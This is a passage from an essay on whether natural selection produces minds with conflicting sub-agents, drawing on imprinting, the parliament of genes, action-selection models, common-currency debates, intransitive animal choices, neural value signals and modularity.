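His theory also seems to explain only some conflicting desires. A student torn between seeing her friends and studying for an exam is not choosing between her mother's relatives and her father's. Imprinted genes could affect her choice only through some general tendency, such as impulsiveness, that also had different effects on maternal and paternal relatives in the past.

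### Why opposed genes can build a consistent chooser

Spurrett's main objection is that imprinting, even where it affects behaviour, is no reason to expect inconsistent choices. He begins with the size of the chimeras. Imprinted genes may make a mouse larger or smaller than would be best for its genes as a whole, but the mouse still has one definite size. Similarly, if paternal genes promote crying and maternal genes reduce it, a baby may cry more or less than would be best for its genes as a whole, but it still has one definite tendency to cry.

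The best rule for Bob's genes as a whole is to help Maddy when *B* > 4*C*. Suppose that the opposed effects of his maternal and paternal genes leave him with the rule of helping when *B* > 3*C*. He will sometimes help when his genes as a whole would do better if he refused. But if he always follows this rule, his choices will be consistent with a single stable ranking.

Haig considers the objection that people should have evolved a consistent set of biases, and answers that they need not have done so if their genes conflict. Spurrett thinks Haig confuses two claims in this answer. Genetic conflict gives a reason to doubt that people's behaviour consistently serves their genes as a whole, but it doesn't follow that their behaviour is inconsistent with itself.

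I see no easy way round this objection for Haig's side.

If Bob's rule varied from day to day between *B* > 2*C* and *B* > 4*C*, his choices would be inconsistent. Maternal genes benefit from a lower threshold and paternal genes from a higher one, but neither benefits from a threshold that varies, so something else would have to explain the variation.

### Could genes build rival agents?

A mind might make consistent choices and still contain opposed sub-agents, so Spurrett considers separately whether imprinted genes could produce them. He first supposes that a single system weighs all of a person's options. A gene that affects this system can add or remove a preference, or make one stronger or weaker. These changes would alter what the person chooses, but they wouldn't divide the system into agents, even if the genes responsible had opposed interests.

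However, one gene might promote crying while another cancels its effect, as *Igf2* and *Igf2r* do with growth. The baby would then waste energy on both and cry no more than before.

Waste of this kind might produce motive competition, a possibility that Spurrett does not assess. In the earlier example, people had an appetite of strength 10 and an aversion to overeating of strength 4. If selection on paternal genes strengthened the appetite to 16, and selection on maternal genes strengthened the aversion to 10, the net urge to eat would still be 6. People would eat the same as before, but both motives would be stronger. If people feel the strength of each motive separately, this would come close to the struggle that Hamilton described. Nobody has shown that any pair of human motives evolved in this way.

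Spurrett then considers minds with more than one system for choosing, such as habit and planning. He thinks it very unlikely that a new system could evolve through imprinting to serve the interests of imprinted genes, because imprinting works by making existing genes more or less active. But he concedes that imprinted genes could exploit an existing division of labour if one system's influence on behaviour benefited maternal genes more than paternal genes, or the reverse, and if imprinting could change the balance between the systems. The systems could then become proxies for opposed genetic interests, although neither evolved for that purpose.

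Haig speculates that "reason" and "passion" might roughly correspond to the regions where maternal and paternal cells settled in the chimeras. If a larger hypothalamus gave passion more influence over behaviour, and paternal genes gained from that, selection could favour paternal genes that enlarged it. The chimeras suggest that imprinting can affect how much different regions grow, but there is much less evidence that a larger hypothalamus would give passion more influence or that paternal genes would gain from it.

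Crespi and Badcock made a similar proposal in 2008. They argued that maternal genes promote thinking about other people's minds and paternal genes promote thinking about mechanical causes, and that psychosis results when the maternal influence is too strong and autism when the paternal influence is. They didn't claim that people with these conditions suffer more inner conflict.

Spurrett says readers may take his conclusion as a qualified endorsement or a qualified rejection of Haig's idea. It is closer to a rejection of what Trivers wrote, because paternal genes can make a brain region grow larger without making it a paternal self.

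### The parliament of genes

Showing that some genes would gain from a behaviour doesn't show that the behaviour will evolve. For example, Patten found in a genetic model that X-chromosome variants which benefit males can spread more easily than those which benefit females, if a male's single copy has as much effect as a female's two. This is despite the fact that females have two X chromosomes and males have one, so a gene on the X spends two thirds of its time in females and might be expected to evolve effects that benefit them. Without the assumption of equal effect, the result can reverse.

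The biologist Egbert Leigh argued that a few genes are unlikely to keep spreading at the organism's expense. Their spread harms nearly all its other genes, so selection favours any of those genes that can stop it. He called the genome a "parliament of genes", in which these other genes hold the majority. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, worked out when selection would favour genes that suppress the few.

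Suppose an animal normally has 10 offspring, so that a given version of a gene, carried in one copy, reaches 5 of them on average. A new version changes the animal's behaviour so that it gets into 75 per cent of the offspring, but reduces their number to 8. This version reaches 6 offspring, so it spreads. Versions of unrelated genes now reach only 4. A gene that suppresses the new version but itself reduces the number of offspring by 0.5 would bring the total back to 9.5 and reach 4.75 of them, so the suppressor spreads too. The new version then also reaches 4.75, fewer than the 5 it would reach if it did not change the animal's behaviour, so it disappears.

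If the selfish version had reduced the number of offspring only to 9.7, suppressing it would have done more harm than leaving it alone. The selfish version would have survived, but with little effect on the animal. In the model, a selfish gene that escapes suppression can therefore do no more harm than suppression would. Scott and West think that suppressing one gene usually does very little harm, because cells can destroy its messenger RNA before they make any protein from it.

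Selfish genes also tend to bring about their own suppression. A version with a stronger effect often spreads faster than a weaker one, so the effect grows until the benefits of suppression outweigh its drawbacks. Scott and West found the same pattern in a model of a gene for helping relatives that is active only when inherited from the mother.

Suppressors take time to appear, and during that time a selfish gene can have its full effect. Let θ be the share of the genome that would gain from the change in behaviour. If selfish genes and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the long-run average effect is about θ/(1 − θ) of the full effect. Scott and West estimate that θ is about 0.04 for the human genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters, so the average is roughly 4 per cent of the full effect.

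They don't estimate θ for imprinted genes, for which the answer is less clear. If only already imprinted genes count, and humans have about 20,000 genes, then θ is at most 0.05 and the average effect is again small. But half of Bob's genes came from his mother, and all of them would gain if he helped Maddy when *B* is between 2*C* and 4*C*. If any gene could easily become imprinted, θ would be close to 0.5 and the formula would give nearly the full effect, though it is only a rough guide for such large groups. The size of this conflict may therefore depend on how easily genes become imprinted.

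The best evidence for the parliament of genes comes from genes that distort the sex ratio. Some X chromosomes in fruit flies carry genes that kill sperm with a Y chromosome, so the male has mostly daughters. In most species with such a gene, researchers have found suppressors on other chromosomes. When they introduced a distorter into laboratory populations of two species, suppression evolved. Crosses between species can also produce skewed sex ratios that neither species shows, because the offspring inherit a distorter without its suppressor. These results show that suppression works against genes that strongly distort the sex ratio. Nobody has done comparable experiments on a gene that affects what an animal wants. Scott and West also do not claim that selfish genes never have large effects.

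If the parliament theory is right about most cases, conflicts like the one between Trivers's two selves should be rare. In its main model, a suppressed gene disappears and one that escapes suppression changes behaviour only slightly, so neither produces a lasting struggle. Lasting conflict is more likely when the two sides are evenly matched and both stay active, as with the growth genes in mice.

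### The paradox of the organism

Organisms behave as though they had a single purpose, although selfish genes and cancer cells inside them can spread at their expense. Biologists call this the paradox of the organism. Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023), in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, divide selfish elements into those that distort their own transmission and those that distort the organism's traits. Only the second kind could easily affect desires, since an element of the first kind, such as a gene that destroys rival sperm, spreads whether or not the animal's behaviour changes. Patten and colleagues argue that organisms stay unified partly because most of what is good for an organism is also good for its parts, and partly because organisms can suppress selfish elements. They also call for quantitative measures of internal conflict, which would help to show how much remains.

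In December 2025 Harvard University Press published *The Paradox of the Organism*, a collection edited by Ågren and Patten. Scott and West open it with a chapter that uses inclusive fitness to resolve the paradox, and Patten writes about the internal conflicts that organisms can tolerate. The philosopher Samir Okasha compares conflict within genomes with conflict within people.

The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat asks in what sense levels of selection, such as genes and organisms or individuals and groups, can conflict. The standard example is altruism, because groups with altruists do better than groups without them, but altruists do worse than the other members of their group. In a 2024 article, Bourrat argued that selection at one level can be independent of selection at another only in a weak sense, never wholly, because the higher level is made of the lower one. The selfish gene in the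 example above shows this dependence, since it reached 6 offspring only because the animal had 8.

According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Paradox of the Organism* (2025), an evolutionary biologist argues in one chapter that conflict between levels is a metaphor, and that selfish parts such as cancers are separate from the organism and its interests. On that view, an organism's interests are not divided, because anything that works against them does not count as part of the organism.

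Neither of these doubts weakens Haig's argument much. Maternal and paternal genes are at the same level, so they can conflict even if selection at two levels is not independent. It may make sense to treat a cancer as an intruder, but it is much harder to treat Bob's maternal genes as one, because they are half of his genome and helped to build all of him.

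## The case that selection favours a unified chooser

Different acts may benefit different genes in Bob, but he has only one body, and he can't both give Maddy his food and keep it. Every animal has this problem. A deer that is hungry and frightened can graze or run, and if it tries to do both, it will eat little and escape slowly.

Even if each clash between desires matters too little for selection to remove it, a genetic variant that improved how an animal settles all its clashes could have a large effect on fitness. This is the strongest reason to doubt that selection ignored internal conflict. On this view, selection built a unified chooser, an animal that compares its options on one scale and then does one thing.

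The case for a unified chooser begins with control of the muscles. The physiologist Charles Sherrington argued in 1906 that competing reflexes converge on a "final common path", where only one can control the muscles. Spurrett (2018) adds in *The Descent of Preferences* that an animal could even harm itself by simultaneously and strongly contracting muscles that move a joint in opposite directions.

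### How one act wins

Many models of action selection use mutual inhibition, in which each urge weakens the others in proportion to its own strength. If this continues until only one urge is left, modellers call it winner-take-all selection.

Suppose an animal's urge to eat has strength 10 and its urge to drink has strength 9. In every round, each urge falls by a fifth of the other's current strength.

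| Round | Urge to eat | Urge to drink |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 3.7 | 0 |

A small initial difference between the two urges has fully decided what the animal does. It goes to the food rather than to a spot halfway between the food and the water, where an average of the two urges might have taken it.

Closer contests take longer. If the urge to drink starts at 6, it disappears in 4 rounds, and if it starts at 9.9, it disappears in 14. (An exact tie would never end, but nerve cells are noisy enough to break one.) The longer contests explain part of Haig's puzzle about why people find it hard to choose between nearly equal options. They don't explain a whole day of agonising, because reducing the difference from 1 to 0.1 adds only six rounds.

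Mutual inhibition doesn't stop an animal from changing its mind too often. Suppose the food and the water are five minutes' walk apart, and each minute of eating or drinking reduces that need by 1. An animal that always served its stronger need, and stayed where it was when the two were equal, would eat for two minutes, walk to the water, drink for two minutes and walk back. It would spend 19 minutes eating and drinking and 45 minutes walking by the time it had met both needs.

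A simple remedy is to add a bonus to whatever the animal is already doing. With a bonus of 5, it eats for seven minutes, drinks until it has had enough, and goes back to finish eating. It now walks for only 10 minutes. The bonus makes its behaviour depend on where it is. If its hunger is 6 and its thirst is 8, it will keep eating if it is at the food and keep drinking if it is at the water. Its options differ between the two places, because it must walk to whichever resource it is not at, so its choices only look inconsistent.

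In vertebrates, much of this selection may take place in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney proposed in 1999 that the basal ganglia work as a central switch. Their output cells fire constantly, which suppresses many movements. A strong signal for one act silences the cells that restrain it while the others keep firing, so the animal performs only that act. The proposal has been influential, but some researchers think the basal ganglia mainly control how vigorously an animal moves once other brain regions have determined the action.

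The neuroscientist Paul Cisek has suggested that the brain partly prepares several movements at once, and that these compete while it is still working out their details. On this account, which Spurrett finds promising, there is no separate stage at which the brain chooses.

None of these mechanisms removes the losing motive. In the example, the animal's thirst stays at 9 for the seven minutes it spends eating. It still wants to drink, just as the forager still wants the meat while he runs from the lion.

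### Two kinds of common currency

A switch that picks the strongest urge is useful only if the strengths are about right. A common currency would measure those strengths on a single scale. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, compares two well-known arguments for a common currency and shows that they have different conclusions.

McNamara and Houston argued in 1986 that anyone who explains behaviour by its evolutionary advantage needs a common currency for comparing the benefits and drawbacks of different acts. That currency is fitness. For an animal partway through its life, biologists use reproductive value, which is roughly the number of offspring it can still expect to have given its present condition. McNamara, Houston and Collins use reproductive value to compare actions, and *A general framework for modelling trade‐offs in adaptive behaviour*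 (Houston, Fromhage and McNamara) brings trade-offs among energy, danger and reproduction into a single scheme.

Suppose a bird will raise four young on average if it survives the winter. A thin bird has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if it hides. If it feeds, a hawk has a 2 per cent chance of catching it, but if it escapes the hawk, its chance of surviving rises to 95 per cent. Hiding is therefore worth 0.90 × 4, or 3.6 young, and feeding 0.98 × 0.95 × 4, or about 3.72. A fat bird has a 97 per cent chance of surviving if it hides and a 98 per cent chance if it feeds and escapes the hawk. For this bird, hiding is worth 3.88 young and feeding about 3.84. So the thin bird should feed and the fat one should hide.

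The biologist did this calculation, and the bird may do nothing like it. Shizgal and Conover (1996), however, concluded that orderly choice is possible only if the animal itself represents the utility of all competing rewards on one dimension. Their rats chose between a sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain, which rats will work to obtain. The rats took account of the reward they would have to give up, and they valued a combination of sugar and stimulation at roughly the sum of its parts.

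Spurrett calls McNamara and Houston's kind of currency "ultimate", because it describes a pattern in what animals do, and Shizgal and Conover's kind "proximal", because it is part of the process that produces choices. An animal can have an ultimate currency without a proximal one. The giant sea slug eats almost any animal matter it meets, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but it doesn't eat its own eggs while it is laying them, which is good for its fitness. During laying it releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving, so it spares its eggs without comparing the value of a meal with the value of its offspring.

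Many birds lay close to the number of eggs that would maximize their lifetime reproduction, but there is little reason to think that rewards could train a bird to lay more. Conversely, animals will work for sweeteners that contain no nourishment, so an inner scale can rank options in an order that doesn't match fitness.

The choices of Shizgal and Conover's rats are better evidence of an inner scale than behaviour that merely serves fitness. No rat's ancestor had an electrode in its brain, so selection can't have given rats a special rule for trading stimulation against sugar. The rats must have used something more general. This doesn't show that every orderly choice needs such a scale, and Spurrett thinks that claim is stronger than he needs.

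### Do animals need preferences?

Spurrett himself claims that preferences are a good solution to a problem many animals have. He uses "preference" to mean a brain state that represents the expected value of an act or outcome. Preferences needn't be conscious, and he thinks some insects have them.

Acts have many kinds of costs and benefits. A trip to a waterhole uses energy and time, may expose the animal to a predator, and may bring a drink and a chance to mate. Calories can't serve as the common scale because sometimes the animal lacks water or time instead. A more abstract scale would let it compare all these things, and an animal that compared them well would achieve more with the same body. Spurrett therefore expects selection to favour preferences when their benefits outweigh the costs of building and running them, and when suitable variants are available.

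The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that most animals need to represent value. Spurrett sets out Sterelny's argument in *The Natural History of Desire* before criticising it. The argument contrasts an animal's surroundings with the inside of its body. Other organisms gain from deception. Cuckoos lay eggs that look like a reed warbler's, and some predators imitate the flashes that fireflies use to find mates. An animal surrounded by such tricks benefits from combining many clues into something like a belief. But the parts of one body all benefit from its reproduction and gain nothing by hiding their condition from each other, so signals of hunger and thirst should become clear and reliable. Sterelny thinks an animal with such signals and a built-in order of priority among its drives can usually manage without representing the value of anything.

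Sterelny starts from an especially strong form of unity and concludes that it makes a common scale less necessary, not that animals are divided.

Spurrett has three replies. The first is that honest signals can still be hard to interpret. The human nose, for example, has about eight cold receptors to one warm receptor and the cheeks have about four to one, and the body has to combine their signals somehow. (The interests of a body's parts may also differ, as the dispute over imprinted genes shows, and parasites have interests of their own.)

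Spurrett also argues that knowing what the body needs doesn't settle how to meet the need. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A thirsty one can drink or eat, because most food contains water. Fixed priorities are a poor way to make such choices. If safety always came before food, an animal would give up any amount of food to avoid the slightest increase in danger. But very hungry animals often accept risks that well-fed ones avoid.

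Spurrett's last reply is that Sterelny is looking for the wrong thing. Sterelny associates preferences with representing a goal and reasoning about how to reach it, which perhaps few animals do. In Spurrett's account, a preference only has to represent how rewarding an act is likely to be. He accepts that a drive does much the same job if it represents how urgent a need is and combines this with information about the opportunities at hand.

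Much of the dispute is therefore about words. The remaining question is whether most animals compare needs by degree or rank them in a fixed order. The risks that hungry animals take suggest that at least some comparison by degree is common, but that doesn't require one scale for everything. Spurrett himself thinks an animal might compare foods in fine detail and yet switch from feeding to fleeing whenever danger passes a threshold.

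Spurrett also gives reasons to expect some conflict even from a well-designed system of preferences. Consulting a central record of what things are worth would be slow, so the brain systems that direct attention may keep their own simplified copies. These copies can then conflict with the original. His example is an addict who has given up a drug but still turns towards things associated with it.

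In *From fitness to utility*, Sterelny thinks people are probably "mixed motivation bundles of kludges", but that with practice and a supportive environment they may come close to ideal rationality in the situations that matter most to their lives. On this view, a person may choose consistently about work and food but erratically in an unfamiliar laboratory game.

### Unity of purpose

The philosopher Samir Okasha discusses a more basic kind of unity in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He asks when biologists are justified in treating something as an agent with goals. According to Jonathan Birch's review, *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, Okasha requires that the thing's adaptations serve a single purpose. An organism usually qualifies because its parts contribute to its reproduction or inclusive fitness, provided that selfish genes don't disrupt this too much. Most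 groups of animals don't qualify, because their members compete with one another.

Birch objects that this can't be enough. The parts of a watch also serve one purpose, but nobody explains a watch by treating it as an agent. He thinks organisms differ from watches because their behaviour is flexible, so they face something like choices.

An organism can have unity of purpose and still have a mind with opposed parts. Livnat and Pippenger's conflicting agents all belonged to a system with one purpose. Okasha's condition explains when it makes sense to ask whether an organism chooses well. If an organism's adaptations served several purposes, there would be no single standard for judging its choices.

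Even a perfectly unified organism might not choose rationally. Birch describes a case, originally from Robson, in which organisms choose between two lotteries. Lottery A gives 1 or 9 offspring with equal probability, and lottery B gives 1 or 8. Any individual that wants offspring should choose A. But suppose that everyone who chooses A has the same luck, as they would if it depended on the weather, while each individual who chooses B has its own luck. In a large population, those who choose B then average 4.5 offspring in every generation. Over one good and one bad generation, the A lineage multiplies by 9 × 1, or 9, and the B lineage by 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20, so selection favours B.

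An organism that always chooses B has no internal conflict and chooses consistently between the two lotteries, but its preference violates every standard theory of rational choice. Selection could therefore favour unified choosers without favouring rational ones.

### The money pump

Economists have a separate argument against inconsistent choice. The woman who preferred cake to fruit, fruit to cheese, and cheese to cake might pay 10 pence to exchange any dessert for one she prefers. If she starts with fruit, she will pay to exchange it for cake, then the cake for cheese, and then the cheese for fruit. She then has the dessert she started with and 30 pence less. Someone who kept offering her these exchanges could take all her money, so economists call her a money pump.

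Selection would act strongly against circular preferences if anything in nature exploited animals in this way, but there seems to be no well-documented case of one species living off the circular preferences of another. Predators that lure fireflies exploit a fixed response to a signal rather than circular preferences. To exploit circular preferences, an exploiter would have to offer the right exchanges in the right order, repeatedly, and gain something each time. Most animals don't trade, and an animal that has eaten one food can't exchange it for another.

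Animals could lose in the same way without an exploiter. Suppose an animal prefers patch A to patch B, B to C, and C to A, and from each patch it can see only the one it prefers. It would walk in circles, using energy and exposing itself to predators. But this takes an unlucky arrangement of patches, because the animal would stop circling if it could see all three at once or if each patch it left was soon empty. The bonus for continuing what it is already doing would also protect it if its preferences were weak.

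The money pump is a good argument about traders in a market but a much weaker one about foraging animals. An animal that makes a circular choice usually loses only the difference in value between the options, which may be very small.

### Circular choices in animals

Some animals do seem to choose in circles. In a study reported in 2001, Thomas Waite offered grey jays raisins inside wire-mesh tubes. Going further into a tube presumably seemed more dangerous to the birds. They preferred one raisin 28 centimetres in to two at 42 centimetres, and two at 42 centimetres to three at 56. If they had given each option a single score, they would also have preferred the one raisin to the three, but they did not. In earlier experiments by Sharoni Shafir, some honeybees chose in circles among artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar.

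One explanation is that the animals compare options feature by feature. Suppose a difference of one raisin counts for 1, a difference of two counts for 3, and every extra 14 centimetres counts for 1.2 against an option. One raisin then beats two, and two beat three, because the extra distance (1.2) outweighs the extra raisin (1). But three raisins beat one, because the extra food counts for 3 and the extra distance for only 2.4.

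Other results suggest that animals choose consistently. Devin Arbuthnott and colleagues reported in 2017 that male fruit flies ranked females from different genetic lines consistently. Cynthia Schuck-Paim and colleagues found in 2004 that an apparently irrational shift in starlings' preferences disappeared when they controlled for how much the birds had eaten. Experiments that don't control for hunger can therefore make animals' choices seem less consistent than they are.

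Circular choices can even be the best ones. Houston, McNamara and Steer showed in 2007 that an animal whose decisions maximize fitness can violate transitivity, the rule that anything which prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows one way this can happen. A bird needs 2 units of food by nightfall or it will die. It can feed once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and it can rest safely as soon as it has enough. There are three kinds of site:

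- Site A always gives 1 unit, with a 10 per cent risk of death on each visit.
- Site B is safe, but it gives 2 units half the time and nothing otherwise.
- Site C always gives 2 units, with a 15 per cent risk of death on each visit.

Each day only two of the sites are open, and both stay open all day. The table shows the bird's chance of survival for each starting site, assuming it does the best it can from there.

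| Open sites | If it starts at the first | If it starts at the second | Best start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 81% | 75% | A |
| B and C | 92.5% | 85% | B |
| C and A | 85% | 81% | C |

The bird goes to A rather than B, to B rather than C, and to C rather than A, so no ranking of the three sites fits its choices. Site B is a good place to start only if C is open, because a bird that finds nothing at B in the morning can still get 2 units at C in the afternoon. The choices do fit a ranking of whole plans, with "B, then C if necessary" at the top. The bird is a unified chooser, but someone who recorded only its morning choices would conclude that it was not.

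Comparing features separately, a change in hunger and good planning can thus all produce circular choices without opposed sub-agents.

### Looking for a value signal in the brain

If animals have a proximal currency, researchers should be able to find it. In experiments by Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher, monkeys chose between targets by looking at them and received juice as a reward. Before each choice, the activity of cells involved in an eye movement varied with how much juice that movement was likely to bring.

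Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, reviews evidence that activity in people's ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of very different goods, including food, money, attractive faces and social approval. This activity also predicts how people will trade one good for another. More recently, *Distinct contributions of prefrontal, parietal, and cingulate signals to exploratory decisions* (2026) reported that a medial prefrontal signal followed the value of the coming decision, whether to accept an option or to keep exploring. These findings are correlations, however, and valuable options also tend to attract more attention, so the signals may partly reflect attention.

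The evidence from a nearby region, the orbitofrontal cortex, is conflicting. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes many findings that single cells there represent the value of an offer. For instance, cells that respond to the smell associated with a juice respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. But Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, found little sign that the region compares the total values of options. Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of getting them, with separate coloured bars showing the two features. At any moment, only about 10 per cent of the 322 recorded cells reflected both features of the chosen drink in the way a total value would, while between 20 and 30 per cent reflected just one. The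 cells seemed to compare sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, depending on where the monkey was looking.

A monkey that compares features separately can still make the same choices as a unified chooser. Suppose each level of sweetness counts for 2 and each level of probability counts for 3. A monkey that scored each drink as a whole would give 14 to a drink with sweetness 4 and probability 2, and 16 to a drink with sweetness 2 and probability 4, so the second would win by 2. A monkey that compared the features separately would count 4 in favour of the first drink for sweetness and 6 in favour of the second for probability, and the second would again win by 2. The two methods always give the same choice as long as differences add up like this. The jays' circle arose because a difference of two raisins counted for more than twice a difference of one. Perkins and Rich found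 that adding up the features in this way described their monkeys' choices well.

The monkeys still had to weigh a difference in sweetness against a difference in probability, and Sripada regards that as using a common currency too. So the experiment casts doubt on one account of where and how the brain combines these factors, but much less on the idea that it combines them.

The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv object more generally that an animal can learn to act well without learning what its options are worth. A program can learn to play rock, paper, scissors by making moves more likely after they succeed and less likely after they fail. It ends up choosing each move a third of the time, and these tendencies are not values. Sripada replies that the program still relied on a single scale, total reward, while it was learning. This is true, but it weakens the claim considerably.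 An animal that used the same reward signal to form each habit separately might have no way to compare two habits when they clash.

Sripada argues that when habit and planning clash, the brain can compare the systems themselves. Suppose planning gives option A a value of 12 and option B a value of 4, while habit favours B without giving it a value. The two outputs can't be compared directly, but the brain could still estimate which system is the better guide at the moment from how accurate it has been, how fast it is and how much effort it takes. Experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman support this. People planned more when the rewards for accuracy were higher, but not in a task where planning didn't improve accuracy. Such a comparison would determine what a person does, but habit and planning would still favour different options.

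### Action without a single criterion

The psychologist Bernhard Hommel doubts that anything in the mind has the job of making behaviour coherent. In *GOALIATH* (2021), he suggests that what looks like the pursuit of a goal is a compromise among criteria from unrelated sources, including biological drives, acquired needs such as the need for achievement, and instructions received a minute ago. Each criterion activates memories of acts that had matching effects. These memories compete, and the one that matches best determines what the person does.

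Someone choosing lunch might be hungry, want to impress a colleague and have to be back by one o'clock. A sandwich from the corner shop would satisfy their hunger and get them back on time, while a restaurant would satisfy their hunger and impress the colleague. The choice depends on how strong each criterion is at that moment. Because the strengths vary over time and have different causes, Hommel sees no guarantee that the resulting choices will be coherent or rational. He also warns that people readily see goals, even in films of moving triangles and circles, so the impression that someone is pursuing a single goal is poor evidence that they are.

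Hommel cites experiments in which people's expectations about the effects of an act influenced how they performed it. For example, brain areas that respond to faces were active before people made a movement that would bring up a picture of a face. These experiments support the idea that people select acts by their expected effects, but they don't show that the criteria lack a common scale.

Hommel's theory may even need a common currency. For the best-matching act to win, its match on hunger has to be combined with its match on punctuality, and the total strength of activation does this. Hommel and Spurrett disagree about whether anything keeps these strengths in proportion. Spurrett expects selection to have tied them roughly to what each act contributes to fitness. Hommel's account gives no reason to expect this of a criterion that came from an instruction or from a need acquired in childhood.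 If Hommel is right, the rates at which people trade one kind of good for another should drift even when neither their condition nor their options have changed. If people have a common currency that follows their needs, those rates should stay fairly steady.

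## Are the conflicting parts inherited or learned?

Suppose a woman who is keeping a religious fast smells fresh bread at noon. She wants to eat, and she also wants to keep the fast. Her hunger has a long evolutionary history, but she had to learn about the fast from other people. The argument from separate desires assumes that people inherit the desires that clash. If they learn one side of most conflicts, the argument explains only the other side. (An argument from limits on design would lose less, because a small brain has to manage learned desires too.)

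No desire comes from genes alone. An inherited desire here means one that people reliably develop in ordinary conditions because selection shaped human development that way. A learned desire depends on particular experiences, such as growing up among people who fast. Many desires are a mix of both. The woman inherited a capacity for hunger, but she is hungry at noon partly because she usually eats then.

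### The case for inherited modules

Many evolutionary psychologists think the mind consists largely of inherited modules. *The modular mind and psychiatry* (2025) defends this view and describes a module as a mechanism that detects particular cues, processes them by its own rules, and produces behaviour, a bodily response or information for other modules.

Those who think the parts are inherited argue that one general mechanism could not have solved all our ancestors' problems, because success means different things in different problems. For example, knowing that a woman is his sister should make a man more willing to share food with her but less willing to mate with her. They also argue that a general mechanism would have too many possibilities to consider, since ten possible acts at each step give a million six-step plans, and that experience often provides too little information to show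 which acts work.

Cosmides and Tooby (1995) argue in *From Evolution to Adaptations to Behavior* that inherited modules are compatible with the enormous variation in people's behaviour. They say researchers should look for uniformity in the mechanisms, not in what people do. Two people with the same mechanisms may act differently because one is stronger or healthier, or has more siblings to rely on.

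These arguments are weaker against Dunbar's short list of inherited needs, because a mind with those needs and a great capacity to learn could acquire separate habits for sharing food and choosing a mate.

### Shared brain regions and learned specialisation

Much of the dispute goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who proposed in 1983 that modules are fast and automatic, have fixed places in the brain, develop in the same way in everyone, and work without drawing on a person's other knowledge. He thought perception was modular but reasoning was not. Critics such as Bolhuis and colleagues object that the brain is too interconnected, and changes too much with experience, to fit this description. Recognising a threat, for example, involves detecting movement, remembering, feeling and preparing to act.

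*The modular mind and psychiatry* accepts much of this criticism and requires only that a module be specialised for some job. A module can be spread across the brain, share parts with other modules and develop differently in different people. For instance, some researchers attribute the ability to understand other minds to three large brain networks, and others to five specific regions.

This version is more plausible than Fodor's but harder to test, since it fits almost any finding about where in the brain something happens. It is still enough for the argument about conflict, because two inherited desires can use the same brain tissue, just as breathing and swallowing use the same throat. Sharing a part can even make interference more likely, as when people choke on food.

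A more serious difficulty is that a part of the brain may become specialised through learning rather than inheritance. Defenders of modularity often cite a region that responds reliably to faces as an example of a module. But literate adults also have a region that responds strongly to written words. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people's ancestors could not read until much more recently, so natural selection can't have specialised that region for reading.

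Defenders can answer with the anthropologist Dan Sperber's distinction between what a module evolved to process and what it processes now. A face-recognition module also responds to caricatures, and a module for recognising shapes might now process letters. Similarly, a mechanism that evolved to help people follow the customs of a small camp might now help the woman keep her fast. This is a reasonable answer, but defenders who give it concede that she learned the particular desire. The inherited part would be a readiness to acquire desires of that kind.

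### The triune brain

People often picture inner conflict as a primitive animal fighting a rational human. This picture comes from MacLean's theory of the triune, or three-part, brain, which Jacob used when he compared the brain to a horse cart with a jet engine. MacLean assigned movement and basic bodily functions to a reptilian part, emotion to an early mammalian part called the limbic system, and reasoning to the newer cortex. He wrote that people might regard the three as "interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence, memory and subjective experience. If their goals differed, they would be opposed sub-agents. McGill Office for Science and Society's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain* describes the popular version as a crocodile, a mouse and a human fighting for control of the body, and partly blames the astronomer Carl Sagan for spreading it.

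Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen criticized MacLean's triune brain theory in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, which Salon covered in *No, you don't have a "lizard brain"* (2020). *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) gives several reasons to reject the theory. All vertebrates have the same basic brain regions in different proportions, rather than stacked layers, much as an elephant's trunk is a greatly enlarged version of the snout other mammals have. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* adds that the basal ganglia, which MacLean put in his reptilian part, already existed in the earliest jawed fish.

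The three parts also don't work independently. Emotional responses involve the cortex and brainstem as well as the limbic system, and the hippocampus, a major limbic structure, is mainly important for memory. The brain's networks are always active, though their levels of activity change, so there is no fear circuit that lies dormant until a threat appears.

None of this counts against the argument from separate desires, which is about the problems that shaped people's desires, not where those desires are located in the brain. Selection could have modified the same network for two different purposes, millions of years apart. Steffen and colleagues themselves think that survival depends on balancing needs that often conflict, such as finding food and avoiding predators. They propose that interdependent networks balance these needs by predicting what the body will need, but such networks could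 still balance them badly in some situations.

The failure of MacLean's theory removes one reason to believe in opposed sub-agents. If the brain had contained three separate minds, that would have been enough evidence that its parts could have different goals.

### Goals that serve genes and goals that serve people

Some accounts combine inherited and learned parts. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich starts from Dawkins's distinction between replicators, which make copies of themselves, and vehicles, which carry the replicators. Genes are replicators and people are their vehicles. Natural selection shaped people to spread their genes, but people can reject that purpose and pursue their own goals.

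They can do this because genes control complicated animals only loosely. Blackmore explains Stanovich's idea with the example of a robot on Mars. Radio signals take so long to arrive that engineers can't steer the robot directly, so they have to give it general goals and enough intelligence to manage alone. A bacterium's genes, by contrast, may specify exactly what it does in each situation.

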